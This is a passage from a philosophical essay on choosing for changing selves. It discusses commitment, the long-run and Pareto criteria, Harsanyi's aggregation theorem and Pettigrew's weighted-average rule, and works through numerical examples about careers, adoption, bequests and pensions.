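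A choice can also be a poor guide because the person misunderstood her options. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives the example of Norma, who picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, and if she had remembered that, she would have picked the red box of apples. Bernheim calls a choice a mistake if the person had a false picture of her options and would have chosen differently with a true one. By this definition, the naif makes a mistake when she puts off her report in week 1, because she expects to write it in week 2. If she had known she would not write it until week 4, she would have compared a cost of 3 with one of 6.5 and written it at once. The sophisticate at the cinema makes no such mistake, since she correctly predicts what she will do. Her choice can't be disregarded as misinformed, as the naif's can, so disregarding it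 requires a different reason.

Asking the person which of her choices should count may not resolve the remaining conflicts because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, she must answer at some particular time. If she answers in advance, she is as far from the temptation as she was when she made the plan we were trying to assess.

### Committing to the first plan

The sophisticate couldn't hold her later selves to a plan, even though commitment would have benefited all her selves. In *Commitment and welfare*, Caliendo and Findley (2019) investigate how often commitment benefits every self. They find that once the number of selves passes a low threshold, committing to the initial plan can Pareto-dominate what the selves would otherwise do in several standard problems, including investing in a project, doing an unpleasant task and eating a cake.

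In a draft dated February 2015, Caliendo and Findley explain the reasoning using the example of a fruit tree. The tree bears one fruit a day from day 1, and the last fruit appears the day before the tree dies. Suppose a fruit is worth 1 if eaten at once and 2 if eaten the next day, after which it rots. With a β of 0.4, each self eats at once, because 1 is more than 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. On day 0, before there is anything to eat, the owner wants all her later selves to wait.

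If the tree lives for two days, there is only one fruit, and the day-1 self loses by waiting. If it lives for three days, there are two. Without commitment, she eats one unripe fruit on day 1 and another on day 2, which is worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to her. With commitment, she eats a ripe fruit on day 2 and another on day 3, which is worth 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The other selves prefer commitment too. The day-2 self gets 2.8 with commitment. Without it, she gets 1 if she ignores the past, or 2 if she counts it in full. The day-3 self gets 2 instead of nothing if she ignores the past, or 4 instead of 2 if she counts it in full.

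How long the tree must live depends on how impatient she is and how much the fruit improves. With a β of 0.1, the tree must live for 11 days. If an unripe fruit is three-quarters as good as a ripe one, the tree must live for 6 days with a β of 0.4 and 29 days with a β of 0.1. These thresholds hold for any weight on the past up to full weight, because the day-1 self is always the last to agree, and she has no past to consider.

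More selves make agreement easier here because each extra day adds both a self and an unripe fruit that the day-1 self would rather have eaten ripe. She controls only her own day, so the longer the tree lives, the less of the outcome she controls. If the options stayed the same, another self could only make it harder for all of them to agree.

The effect of attitudes to the past is clearer in the cake model, where a fixed amount of cake must last several days and each day's utility is the logarithm of that day's slice. With four days, a β of ½ and a δ of 1, the sophisticated selves eat 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the cake, whereas the initial plan is to eat a quarter each day. If the selves ignore the past, they all prefer the initial plan, the day-1 self only slightly. If they count the past in full, the day-2 self prefers the unequal slices because she still values the large slice eaten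 on day 1. Caliendo and Findley find that, for values of β from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold is 4 to 6 days if the selves ignore the past and 8 or 9 if they count it in full.

These results assume that the selves predict each other correctly and care about one another's consumption. If each cared only about its own day, any change to the outcome would harm at least one self. Some selves also benefit far more than others. In a seven-day example with a β of 0.8, a δ of 0.95 and no concern for the past, the first self would give up 0.85 per cent of the cake for commitment, while the last would give up about 34 per cent.

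Even where commitment helps every self, the first plan may not be the only one that does. In the four-day cake example with no concern for the past, slices of 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent would also be better for every self than the slices they would eat without commitment. The day-1 self prefers this plan to equal slices, and the day-4 self prefers equal slices. The Pareto criterion gives the selves a reason to accept some commitment, but it doesn't give the first self the right to decide which. An advance plan also doesn't always dominate what the person would do without commitment. In February, the report-writer would plan to write in week 1, but we have seen that this doesn't dominate writing in week 2, as the sophisticate does.

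### The long-run criterion

O'Donoghue and Rabin avoid such stalemates by judging every outcome by its *long-run utility*, the sum of the utilities in all periods, with the constant discounting of δ but without β. An imaginary self looking ahead from before the first period would rank outcomes the same way, because β would reduce the utility in every period by the same proportion.

By this measure, the film-goer does best in week 4. She is 5 worse off if she goes in week 3 and 10 worse off if she goes in week 1. The report-writer does best in week 1. She is 2 worse off if she writes in week 2 and 10 worse off if she writes in week 4. The long-run criterion settles both comparisons that the Pareto criterion left open, and it measures how large the losses are. O'Donoghue and Rabin need such a measure for their claim that a small present bias can do severe harm, because the Pareto criterion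 could show that every self was worse off but not that the harm was severe. They find that only naive people risk severe harm from a small bias when costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people do when rewards are immediate.

Critics ask why the view from before the first period should count for more than later views. Caliendo and Findley quote Gul and Pesendorfer's complaint that a planner who follows it is "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves." The question has practical consequences for policies such as cigarette taxes. Rasmusen (2012) notes that Gruber and Kőszegi model these taxes with the goal of maximising the first self's utility, although they recognised that the Pareto criterion might also justify intervention.

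A common defence of the long-run view is that most of the selves share it. When the film-goer compares weeks 3 and 4, only her week-3 self gives the great film extra weight because it is showing now. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that counting can settle the matter. People may make more choices at the last minute than in advance, so counting choices could favour the impatient view. People may also understand their needs best when those needs are immediate. For example, someone who has just eaten may underestimate how hungry she will be tomorrow.

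The long-run view is easier to defend for present bias than for other conflicts. The week-3 self may agree that week 3 is special only because it has arrived. The nobleman's older self would not make a similar concession about his conservatism. If we judged his life by the values he held at the start, we would be taking his younger self's side, and there is no neutral discount rate we could use instead.

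Peitler and Schlag (2024) argue in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that using the first self's utility can even violate a Pareto condition. Their example concerns someone with no present bias, whose selves economists usually assume to be in harmony. If her δ is 0.9 and she can have a pleasure worth 9 today or one worth 10 tomorrow, today's self is indifferent, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. Tomorrow's self would rather have the 10 if she ignores the past, and later selves don't care. Waiting is therefore better by the Pareto criterion, but the first self's utility ranks the two options equally.

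This happens even if tomorrow's self gives some weight to the past. She would share today's indifference only if she valued a past pleasure more than a present one, which Peitler and Schlag find implausible. The violation is narrow. The Pareto criterion takes the first self's preferences into account, so her utility can't favour a course that all the selves rank lower. It can only assign equal value to two courses that the criterion would rank. If today's pleasure were worth 9.1, the two selves would disagree and the criterion would not rank the courses.

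Peitler and Schlag make the same charge against long-run utility, which is identical to the first self's utility when β is 1. But the charge doesn't apply to people with a present bias whose selves ignore the past. With a β of ½, today's self is indifferent between 9 today and 20 tomorrow, while tomorrow's self prefers the 20. Long-run utility is also higher for the 20, since 0.9 × 20 = 18 is more than 9. Leaving out β gives the future more weight, which breaks every such tie in the later selves' favour. The long-run criterion may still be arbitrary in choosing one viewpoint, but for these people it never conflicts with the Pareto criterion.

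### Where the selves conflict

Unanimity does little to resolve the disputes that make changing values a problem. The young nobleman would give the land to the peasants and the older one would keep it, so neither course dominates. A compromise doesn't help, because giving away half the land is worse than giving it all by the young man's ranking, and worse than keeping it all by the older man's. Every division of the estate is a Pareto optimum. Both of Alice's dinners are Pareto optima too, and so are both of the bequests open to the woman who loved first music and then science. In all these cases we know whose rankings to consult, but we don't when the choice itself determines which selves will exist.

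Bernheim thinks we should accept such gaps. If someone will pay $3 for an object in one situation and $5 in another, and neither choice is a mistake, he concludes that owning it is worth at least $3 to her and no more than $5. That range is often enough to guide a decision. For example, she should have the object if it costs $2. But this approach works because her choices differ only in how much she values the object, whereas the nobleman's selves disagree about whether keeping the land is good at all.

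Peitler and Schlag regard the gaps as a reason to look for another rule. They propose rescaling each self's utility so that the worst available option counts as 0 and the best as 1, and adding the results. This ranks every pair of options, but it requires a common scale for the selves' utilities, which the Pareto criterion does not. If the selves ignore the past, the rule favours consumption that rises over a lifetime, because later pleasures also count for the earlier selves who look forward to them.

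Leaving options unranked is different from ranking them as equal, and confusing the two can do harm. Suppose an executor is choosing a bequest for the woman in the earlier example. Her music-loving self rates the music school 6 and the laboratory 4, and her science-loving self rates them 2 and 7. The laboratory then offers to name a scholarship after her, which both selves would like, so its ratings rise to 5 and 8. The executor plans to accept, but he switches to the music school and later to the laboratory without the scholarship. Neither switch violates the Pareto criterion, which ranks neither new choice below the one it replaces, but both selves now get less than they would have got from his original plan. He could prevent this by refusing any option that is worse for both selves than one he has already turned down. But he would then have to stay with the music school, whereas he would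 have kept the scholarship if he had never considered the school.

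## Adding up the selves' utilities

The Pareto criterion can't rank the executor's two original bequests because it ignores how much each self would gain or lose. *Welfarist* rules use that information. They rank outcomes by a function of the utilities the selves assign to them, such as a weighted sum, so they can weigh one self's gain against another's loss.

Rankings alone can't support such trade-offs. Pettigrew compares two groups of three voters choosing between options *a* and *b*. In the first group, the voters assign utilities of 10, 4 and 7 to *a*, and 1, 5 and 3 to *b*. In the second, they assign 5, 1 and 6 to *a*, and 4, 10 and 4 to *b*. The first and third voters prefer *a* in both groups, and the second prefers *b*, so a rule that uses only rankings must give both groups the same result. But *a* has the higher average utility in the first group, 7 to 3, while *b* has the higher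 average in the second, 6 to 4, because the second voter there strongly prefers *b*.

### Harsanyi's theorem

By the 1950s, economists had largely given up the idea of social welfare as a sum of utilities, since nobody seemed able to measure or compare them. Many preferred to let welfare be whatever function suited a person's ethical judgements. John Harsanyi defended the sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome some probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three premises:

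- Each member's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking satisfies them too.
- If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if some member also finds it better, it is better overall.

Given these premises, we can choose a utility scale for each member so that the overall ranking follows the sum of the members' expected utilities.

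An example with two selves shows why. Suppose the young nobleman assigns 10 to giving away all his land and 0 to keeping it, his older self does the reverse, and both assign 5 to giving away half. A coin toss between giving away all the land and keeping it also has an expected utility of 5 for each self. Both are indifferent between the toss and giving away half, so the overall ranking must be too. Because that ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility, the toss is worth the average of its two results. Giving away half must therefore be worth the same average, with no bonus for treating the selves equally. Harsanyi's proof extends this reasoning to all outcomes.

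The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling a self's utilities has the same effect on the sum as doubling its weight, and the doubled utilities represent its preferences as well as the originals do. A chooser could satisfy every premise while giving the older nobleman a thousandth of the young man's weight.

There is also a dispute about what the sum measures. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities come from how people rank gambles and need not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no single precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one. This reply helps Pettigrew less, because he thinks that utility measures the strength of a desire, and that how someone ranks gambles is a fallible measure of that strength, as a thermometer reading is of temperature. A cautious self and a daring self might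 then desire each outcome as strongly as the other does but accept different gambles. If we took their utilities from those gambles, the sum could favour one of them just because of its attitude to risk.

Some of the theorem's assumptions are also harder to accept for selves than for a group of contemporaries. It assumes a fixed set of members, but Aneri's choice of career affects which later self will exist. It assumes that all members use the same probabilities, but selves may disagree about the facts. It also requires both selves to evaluate the coin toss, though the older nobleman won't exist until long after the coin has landed. He may see little value in having once had an even chance of keeping his estate.

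### Pettigrew's rule

Pettigrew proposes a rule that doesn't require a fixed set of selves. The chooser first lists the possible courses of events, describing in each one both what happens around her and what her successive selves value. For each course, she takes a weighted average of the utilities that the selves *in that course* assign to it. She then multiplies each average by the probability of that course if she chooses the option, and adds up the results:

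V(a) = Σ P(s, if a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + …].

Here *a* is the option, *s* is a course of events, U₁, U₂, … are the utilities of the selves in *s*, and the weights α₁, α₂, … add up to 1. The probabilities come only from her present beliefs, because she has already counted what she knows of her other selves' opinions as evidence.

Aneri currently assigns 3 to police work and 5 to conservation work. If she joins the police, her later self will assign 10 to police work and 1 to conservation work. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change, so it will still be worth 5 to her. Suppose she ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight of α and gives her later self the rest. Police work is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation work is worth 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7. The officer's low opinion of conservation work never enters the calculation,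 because she won't exist if Aneri turns down the police. (Leaving out such selves is controversial when the options create different ones.)

The example becomes more realistic if Aneri isn't sure that her values will change. With equal weights, police work is worth 6.5 if they do and 3 if they don't, so she should join the police if the chance of a change is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The case for police work is also stronger here than in the original story, where police work suits the officer only slightly better than conservation work suits Aneri now. If the officer assigned police work 5.5 instead of 10, Aneri should join only if she gave her present self a weight below 1/5.

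A rule that averages utilities separately from beliefs can go against a preference that everyone shares. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Isaak and Jeremy are choosing between an Italian restaurant and a Thai one without knowing the menus. On one possible pair of menus, Isaak assigns 3 to the Italian restaurant and 10 to the Thai, and Jeremy assigns 4 and 3. On the other, Isaak assigns 2 and 1, and Jeremy assigns 1 and 2. Isaak is 90 per cent sure of the second pair of menus and Jeremy is 90 per cent sure of the first. The Italian restaurant therefore has the higher expected utility for both Isaak (2.1 to 1.9) and Jeremy (3.7 to 2.9). But if we average their beliefs and average their utilities, the Thai restaurant wins by 4 to 2.5. If they were successive selves and we combined their averaged utilities with Isaak's beliefs alone, the Thai restaurant would still win, by 2 to 1.7.

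Pettigrew accepts this result because the two agree for different reasons, and he thinks we should combine people's reasons before drawing a conclusion. He compares the case to a flooding mine where ten men are trapped in one of two shafts. Blocking the right shaft would save all ten, blocking the wrong one would save nobody, and blocking neither would save nine. One rescuer is certain that the men are in shaft A, and the other is certain that they are in shaft B. Both think they should block a shaft, but if we give their opinions equal weight, blocking neither is best. The comparison isn't exact, because the rescuers never agree that a *particular* action is better, as Isaak and Jeremy do. But giving up the shared preference has a precedent in theory. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that, when people's beliefs and utilities both differ, an overall ranking that respects every unanimous preference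 often can't satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

### Why an average?

Pettigrew's main argument for averaging is that a compromise should change the parties' attitudes no more than necessary. Suppose three people rate a trip to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and a game of darts at 6, 9 and 3. A joint rating of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be a poor compromise, because ratings of 6 and 4 would be closer to each person's own. If we plot each person's two ratings as a point on a graph, the weighted averages fill the triangle between the three points. A theorem due to Bruno de Finetti shows that, for any point outside the triangle, some other point is closer to all three people's ratings. Moving from a point inside the triangle to any other point takes us further from at least one person's ratings.

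The argument assumes that we measure distance in a straight line, as on an ordinary map. Pettigrew derives this from five conditions. One is that items on which two people agree add nothing to the distance between them. Another is that if two people rank a pair of items the same way, and one of them swaps her ratings of the pair so that they now disagree about which is better, the distance between them must grow.

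The argument depends heavily on this last condition. Suppose we measured distance by adding up the differences on each item, and one self assigned 0 to both the cinema and darts while another assigned 4 to both. A compromise of 4 for the cinema and 0 for darts isn't a weighted average of the two, but its distance from each self is 4, and no other compromise is closer to both. The other four conditions permit this way of measuring distance. The last condition rules it out, but it is less obvious that a compromise between selves must satisfy that condition.

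Even if we accept all five conditions, they don't determine whether police work is worth more than 5. If Aneri joins the police, her selves will rate police work 3 and 10, and every number between those is a weighted average of them. To get a single value, she needs weights, and the rule permits any that add up to 1, including a weight of 1 for her present self. *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* objects that the rule therefore gives Fernando no practical guidance about his pension. We can use the rule to confirm that a decision is rational, but someone must choose the weights before we can use it to recommend one. Pettigrew accepts that rationality alone doesn't determine the weights, and offers separate arguments about which are reasonable.

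He also points out that ordinary expected utility is already a weighted average. You can think of it as averaging over fully informed versions of yourself, one for each way the world might be. When you wonder whether to take an umbrella, one version knows that it will rain and another knows that it won't. The expected utility of taking it is the average of the utilities they assign to taking it, weighted by how likely you think each version is to be right. Averaging across selves resembles this, but only one of the informed versions can be right about the weather, whereas several of Aneri's selves will really exist. A gain to one of them may not make up for a loss to another, and the analogy doesn't show whether it does.

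### Putting the selves on one scale

Comparing Aneri's 3 with the officer's 10 requires a common scale, and the philosopher R. A. Briggs (2015) questioned whether a person's selves have one. As with Alice's dinners, rescaling one self's numbers can change the result. If we halve the officer's numbers, police work can no longer beat conservation work, whatever the weights. Subtracting 6 from both of her original numbers has the same effect.

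The subtraction would make no difference in a group with fixed members, because it would lower the total for every option equally. Here it lowers only the total for police work, since the officer won't exist if Aneri chooses conservation work. The two selves' scales must therefore share a zero as well as a unit, unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit, which differ in both.

Gambles can measure one self's utilities. We can assign 0 to her worst outcome and 100 to her best. If she is then indifferent between some job and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, her utility for the job is 70. Harsanyi remarked that someone who had risked his life to get a university education must value it very highly. But such risks show how much a person values an outcome relative to her own best and worst outcomes, and we still have to compare her best and worst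 with another self's.

Harsanyi's solution uses *empathetic preferences*. Aneri would ask whether she would rather be her present self doing conservation work or the officer doing police work. She would also compare gambles over such combinations, which would give utilities for both selves on one scale. When she compared only the officer's prospects, her ranking would have to match the officer's own. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this in the cases that matter most. Before becoming a parent, he may be unable to judge whether losing his own job now would be worse than watching his child lose theirs. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, find such preferences less conceptually problematic than others have supposed, but don't consider them a promising basis for comparing well-being if well-being consists in satisfying preferences.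 Aneri and the officer may also answer differently. Each could think it better to be herself, and we would again have to decide whose judgement to use.

The *zero-one rule* avoids relying on empathy by giving every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that this makes utilities depend on how vividly someone can imagine extremes. If Michael's utilities run from −10 to 10, the rule converts a lemon ice cream worth 2 to 0.6. If he then imagines a horror worth −30, the ice cream rises to 0.8, although he doesn't want it any more than before. Peitler and Schlag's version uses only the available options, so imagined horrors wouldn't affect it. But with only two careers to choose from, it would treat conservation work as mattering as much to the present Aneri as police work would to the police officer she could become. Both would get 1, so Aneri could never have reason to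 join the police unless her present self had no weight.

Another approach is to find values that haven't changed. If Aneri valued chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much after becoming a police officer as before, we could use the two flavours as fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested a similar method for comparing moral theories. Pettigrew argues that it fails here because a complete description of an outcome includes Aneri's job as well as her dessert, and she comes to value eating chocolate as a police officer more and eating it as a conservation officer less. Leaving the job out of the description doesn't help, because she knows what her job is and her utility for eating chocolate already reflects her satisfaction with it. The difference between how much she values chocolate and vanilla may stay the same, but that would give the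 selves only a common unit, not a common zero.

Pettigrew's own solution, the *matching-intervals* method, compares a change in someone's valuation of one outcome with the gap between two outcomes on her earlier scale. Suppose Aneri at first assigns 10 to running a nature reserve, 5 to conservation work, 3 to police work and 1 to a dull office job. After some years in the police, she judges that her valuation of police work has risen by the old gap between running a reserve and police work. That gap was 7, so police work is now at 10. She also judges that her valuation of conservation work has fallen by the old gap between conservation work and the office job. That gap was 4, so conservation work is now at 1. These two judgements determine the zero and the unit of her scale as an officer.

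Pettigrew considers this a reasonable demand because Aneri has to compare only differences, not the absolute strengths of desires. However, the officer's first judgement is equivalent to saying that police work now matters to her as much as running a reserve once did, so anyone who can make one comparison can make the other. The method therefore still requires comparing how strongly two selves desire things, though it may make the comparison easier because the officer remembers being Aneri. Aneri has to choose a career before the officer can make either judgement, so she can only predict them.

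### How finely to describe the outcomes

Matthias Hild showed in 2001 that averaging beliefs and utilities separately can produce different recommendations depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew thinks his own rule has this problem too. In his example, he is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. Not adopting is worth 1 to each of his selves. At present, he considers it equally likely that she will turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and adopting her is worth 2 to him either way.

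If he adopts her, in five years he will be 75 per cent confident that she has one temperament rather than the other. He will assign 6 to her having that temperament and −10 to her having the other, so being her parent will still be worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2. By the tenth year, he will either be certain that he was right or be 75 per cent confident that she has the other temperament. If he is certain, he will assign 2 to the temperament he believes she has and 0 to the other. If he has changed his mind, he will assign 6 to the temperament he now thinks more likely and −10 to the other. Being her parent will be worth 2 to him in either case.

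If we describe the outcome only as becoming Sophie's parent, every self assigns it a utility of 2, so adopting beats not adopting. Pettigrew then adds Sophie's temperament to the description, weights the three selves equally and gets an average utility of 0, so not adopting comes out better. The table groups his eight possible courses of events into three kinds. Its last column gives probabilities that match the beliefs the later selves are supposed to have.

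| His belief in year ten | Average utility | Pettigrew's probability | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, and right | 10/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Certain, but wrong | −8/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Still uncertain | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Value of adopting | | 0 | 2 |

The value of 0 therefore depends on a one-in-three chance that he will be certain of something false about Sophie. But in the story, he reaches his later beliefs by updating his present ones on evidence. If he now expects the evidence to make him certain, he should also expect that certainty to be correct. With probabilities that fit the story, both descriptions give 2. The two descriptions also agree in general if later selves learn this way and know what they value, and if the weights don't depend on what happens.

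The problem is real, however, when later beliefs are mistaken. Suppose an introverted child would always be worth 4 to a parent and an extroverted one 0. He now thinks the two are equally likely, but expects that as a parent he will convince himself that Sophie is 75 per cent likely to be an introvert, whatever she is like. Being her parent will then seem worth 3 to his later self. If we instead consider her actual temperament and weight the two possibilities by his present beliefs, being her parent is worth only 2 to that self.

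Pettigrew replies that the description should be detailed enough to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Adding more detail then can't change any self's utilities. In the case of the wishful parent, this gives the sensible answer, because convincing himself that Sophie is an introvert doesn't make her one. This is difficult in practice, because the parent would have to list everything that his possible selves might care about, and some of it may not have occurred to him yet. An incomplete description may still be good enough if he has no reason to expect his later beliefs to be biased about what it leaves out.

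### Favouring the worst-off self

An average lets the officer's large gain outweigh the present Aneri's loss. Someone who thinks each self is owed a fair share may prefer a rule that gives more weight to the worst-off self. Rawls proposed the strictest rule of this kind, *maximin*, for the basic institutions of a society. Applied to selves, it would choose the option whose worst-off self has the highest utility. *Prioritarian* rules are less strict and add up the utilities after transforming them so that a gain counts for more if the self who gets it is worse off.

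With one present and one later self, the rules divide over Aneri's choice:

| Rule | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| Sum of square roots | 4.89 | 4.47 | Police |
| Sum of −1/utility | −0.43 | −0.40 | Conservation |
| Maximin | 3 | 5 | Conservation |

These rules still require a common scale for the selves' utilities. To apply maximin, we must know which self is worse off, and prioritarian rules need even more information. If we add 10 to every utility, the average and maximin still select the same options, but the rule that uses −1/utility now selects police work. A prioritarian therefore also has to say what a utility of zero means.

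Rules that give priority to the worst-off self must also violate one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose giving away half the nobleman's land is worth only 4 to each of his selves, with the other numbers as before. Maximin ranks this above either extreme, which would leave one self with 0. But both selves would prefer the coin toss, since each would expect 5. If we apply maximin to each possible result of the toss, we override this unanimous preference. We could instead apply maximin to the selves' expected utilities, which ranks the toss highest. But the overall ranking would then violate the axioms of expected utility, because it would put the toss above both of its possible results. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that this can be reasonable, since a lottery gives each person a fair chance. That defence is less persuasive here than among contemporaries, because only the young man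 will be there for the toss.

Maximin also lets one discontented self decide for all the others. Suppose Aneri includes her fifteen-year-old self, who would have hated both jobs and assigned 2.1 to police work and 2 to conservation work. Maximin now recommends police work, because the teenager minds it slightly less. A weighted average could give the teenager little weight, but Aneri would then have to decide how much her past selves should count.

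### Selves one has not yet been

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes can't know what an outcome would be worth to them until they live through it. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that many people love and many hate, can't learn its taste from a description. Parenthood may be similar, and it may also change what a person values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* also gives opening oneself to love and changing one's place in society as examples. If Paul is right, Aneri may have no number to put in place of the officer's 10.

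Pettigrew and several other philosophers reply that the chooser can treat her own future utility as an uncertain fact. Suppose she is deciding whether to apply to adopt, and is certain that her application would succeed. She learns from talking to parents that 30 per cent of them assign being a parent a utility of −12, 60 per cent assign it 3 and 10 per cent assign it 10. If she takes these as the probabilities for herself, the expected utility of becoming a parent is −3.6 + 1.8 + 1 = −0.8. She needs to know only how likely she is to assign it each utility, not what being a parent is like.

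Paul objects that someone who chose in this way would be alienated from her own decision, because she would be relying on statistics about other people instead of her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the chooser uses the statistics only as evidence about *herself*, which differs from adopting the majority's moral opinions when she can't work out her own. Paul proposes that the chooser instead ask only whether she wants to discover what the experience is like. Pettigrew replies that this ignores most of what makes parenthood good or bad, and that if this were acceptable, the chooser could just as well consider only the moral value of becoming a parent.

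Sarah Moss objects that the statistics don't give the chooser knowledge, because the chooser can't rule out that adoptive parents, or parents with as much help from their families as she would have, differ from parents in general. Moss thinks probabilities that don't amount to knowledge can't be reasons for action when the stakes are high. Pettigrew points out that the same objection would apply to a doctor who chooses a treatment because it cured 98 per cent of patients in a trial, since her own patient may belong to a group in which it works less well. The difficulty is therefore a general one about evidence and isn't specific to transformative experiences.

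The reply to Paul still depends on a common scale. The figures of −12, 3 and 10 are useful only if they measure parenthood on the same scale as the chooser's other utilities, and a parent who calls the experience wonderful hasn't told her where it lies on that scale. She could instead ask parents to make the matching-intervals comparison, by saying which gap between their earlier preferences best matched the change in how much they valued having a child. They are better placed than she is to judge this, but they would be relying on their memories of what they preferred before they had children.

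## How much past and future selves count, and whether the total is stable

Aneri still has to decide how much each of her selves counts, and whether those weights may change as she gets older. Pettigrew thinks a chooser may reasonably favour selves with closer ties to her present self, because they made sacrifices for her, share her memories and beliefs, or share her values.

### Preferences a person has abandoned

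As a small boy, the philosopher R. M. Hare wanted to drive trains. He later imagined being unexpectedly offered a job as an engine driver at eighteen, when he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, and asked whether his old ambition should count at all. Parfit most wanted to be a poet when he was young, and he didn't want this only on condition that he went on wanting it. He likewise asked whether the desire still gave him a reason to write poems after it had gone.

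The condition matters because a desire that depends on its own persistence, like the wish for dessert that Bricker describes, carries no weight once it has gone. If the boy wanted to drive trains only on the condition that he would still want to as an adult, the classicist can turn down the job without thwarting him. Hare's own rule, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), went further and counted only preferences about the time at which a person has them, so a boy's wishes about his adult career carry no weight. Applied strictly, the rule would also disregard what the young nobleman wants to happen to land he will inherit years later.

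The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to base what he does for himself partly on what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew turns this into a rule that gives every past self zero weight in every decision. Because the rule allows no exceptions, a single counterexample would refute it.

Brandt discussed a possible counterexample to the view that past values don't count, which he credited to Parfit and James Griffin. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If only his present and future values count, he should send for one, but many people find this hard to accept. Brandt replied that we can ignore the dying wish because it isn't "ideal". But Brandt also wanted to ignore Bill's past values, and Pettigrew points out that Bill would then have no values left to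 guide him.

Pettigrew's own explanation is that Bill's values haven't changed. Bill still cares more about integrity than about comfort, but terror keeps him from acting on his values, much as anxiety can keep someone from flying even though she thinks a crash is extremely unlikely. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home, and sends for a priest. We are much more willing to accept her request because her values really have changed. If this is right, present values explain our reaction to both cases, so we can't tell from either one whether past values count.

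Pettigrew's positive argument begins with a debt between two people. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped, but never said, that Roshni would go to university. The grandmother has since died, and Roshni is leaning slightly against going. She could reasonably let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Blandine owes a similar debt to her younger self. For years she wanted to be a musician, and she gave up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study particle physics. She has a university place only because of those sacrifices, so Pettigrew thinks she may give her younger self's values some weight when her friends invite her to join a band.

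He then argues that she *must* give them some weight. According to his Beneficiary Principle, a self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves owes their preferences some weight. The minimum weight grows with the size of the sacrifice. The obligation is also stronger if she sought the benefit than if she had no way to refuse it.

Robert Nozick objected to similar principles about taxation by saying that you can't throw a book into someone's house and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that we can have obligations we never agreed to, even if nobody may enforce them. He imagines a kidnapper who lets only one member of a group make decisions at a time. The member making decisions should consider what the others want. But this example supports more than his principle, because she owes the others consideration even if they have done nothing for her. Blandine would then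 owe something to every past self, including those who made no sacrifices.

Another difference between the two cases is that Roshni's grandmother kept her values until she died, whereas Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew answers that, if a person is a group of selves, the younger Blandine also kept her values until she ceased to exist. That answer will satisfy only someone who already thinks of people this way.

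Pettigrew's definition of a sacrifice causes a more serious difficulty. To prevent people from creating obligations by doing unwanted favours, he says that an act isn't a sacrifice if the person doing it expects compensation, or would get it if her intentions succeeded. If Roshni's grandmother taught her *so that* she would go to university, the teaching was an investment and creates no obligation. But the young Blandine practised so that she could become a musician, which looks like an investment too. To make the principle apply, Pettigrew supposes that she worked to leave her later self in a strong position to choose. But then Blandine could honour her younger self's intention by choosing physics. The principle therefore gives the least support to past selves who worked hardest for one particular outcome. It also gives little support to Hare's boy, unless he gave something up for the classicist.

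### How much later selves count

People may discount a delayed benefit partly because they doubt they will live long enough to enjoy it, but that can't explain much. Suppose two blocks of chocolate are worth exactly twice as much to someone as one, yet she would rather have one today than two next week. If the risk of dying were her only reason, she would have to think her chance of dying within the week was 50 per cent or more. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates compares near pleasures to objects that look larger because they are close, which suggests that distance in time is no reason to value later pleasures less.

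Parfit agreed that distance in time alone is no reason to give a self less weight, but he thought weaker psychological connection was. On his view, you may favour your self tomorrow over your self in thirty years, as you might favour a close friend over a stranger. Pettigrew accepts this and uses it to help set the weights in his average.

Parfit's example of the nobleman suggests that shared values matter as well. As a young socialist, he signs a document giving his land to the peasants, and his wife promises him that she won't revoke it. Years later, he asks her to revoke it. The person who received a promise can normally release the person who made it, but Parfit thought she should refuse because she made her promise to the young socialist. Her older husband can't release her from it, any more than a child can release one parent from a promise to the other. He may remember the promise,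 but he no longer has the young man's ideals. Pettigrew concludes that a self should get more weight the closer its values are to the present ones, counting only values that bear on the decision.

Fernando could sign up now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, and his pension scheme would hold him to it. Suppose his past and present selves assign a value of 8 to giving the money away and 5 to keeping it for his children, while his retired self will assign 2 and 6. If the retired self has a weight of α and the other selves share the rest, giving is worth 8(1 − α) + 2α and keeping is worth 5(1 − α) + 6α. Fernando should therefore bind himself if α is below 3/7.

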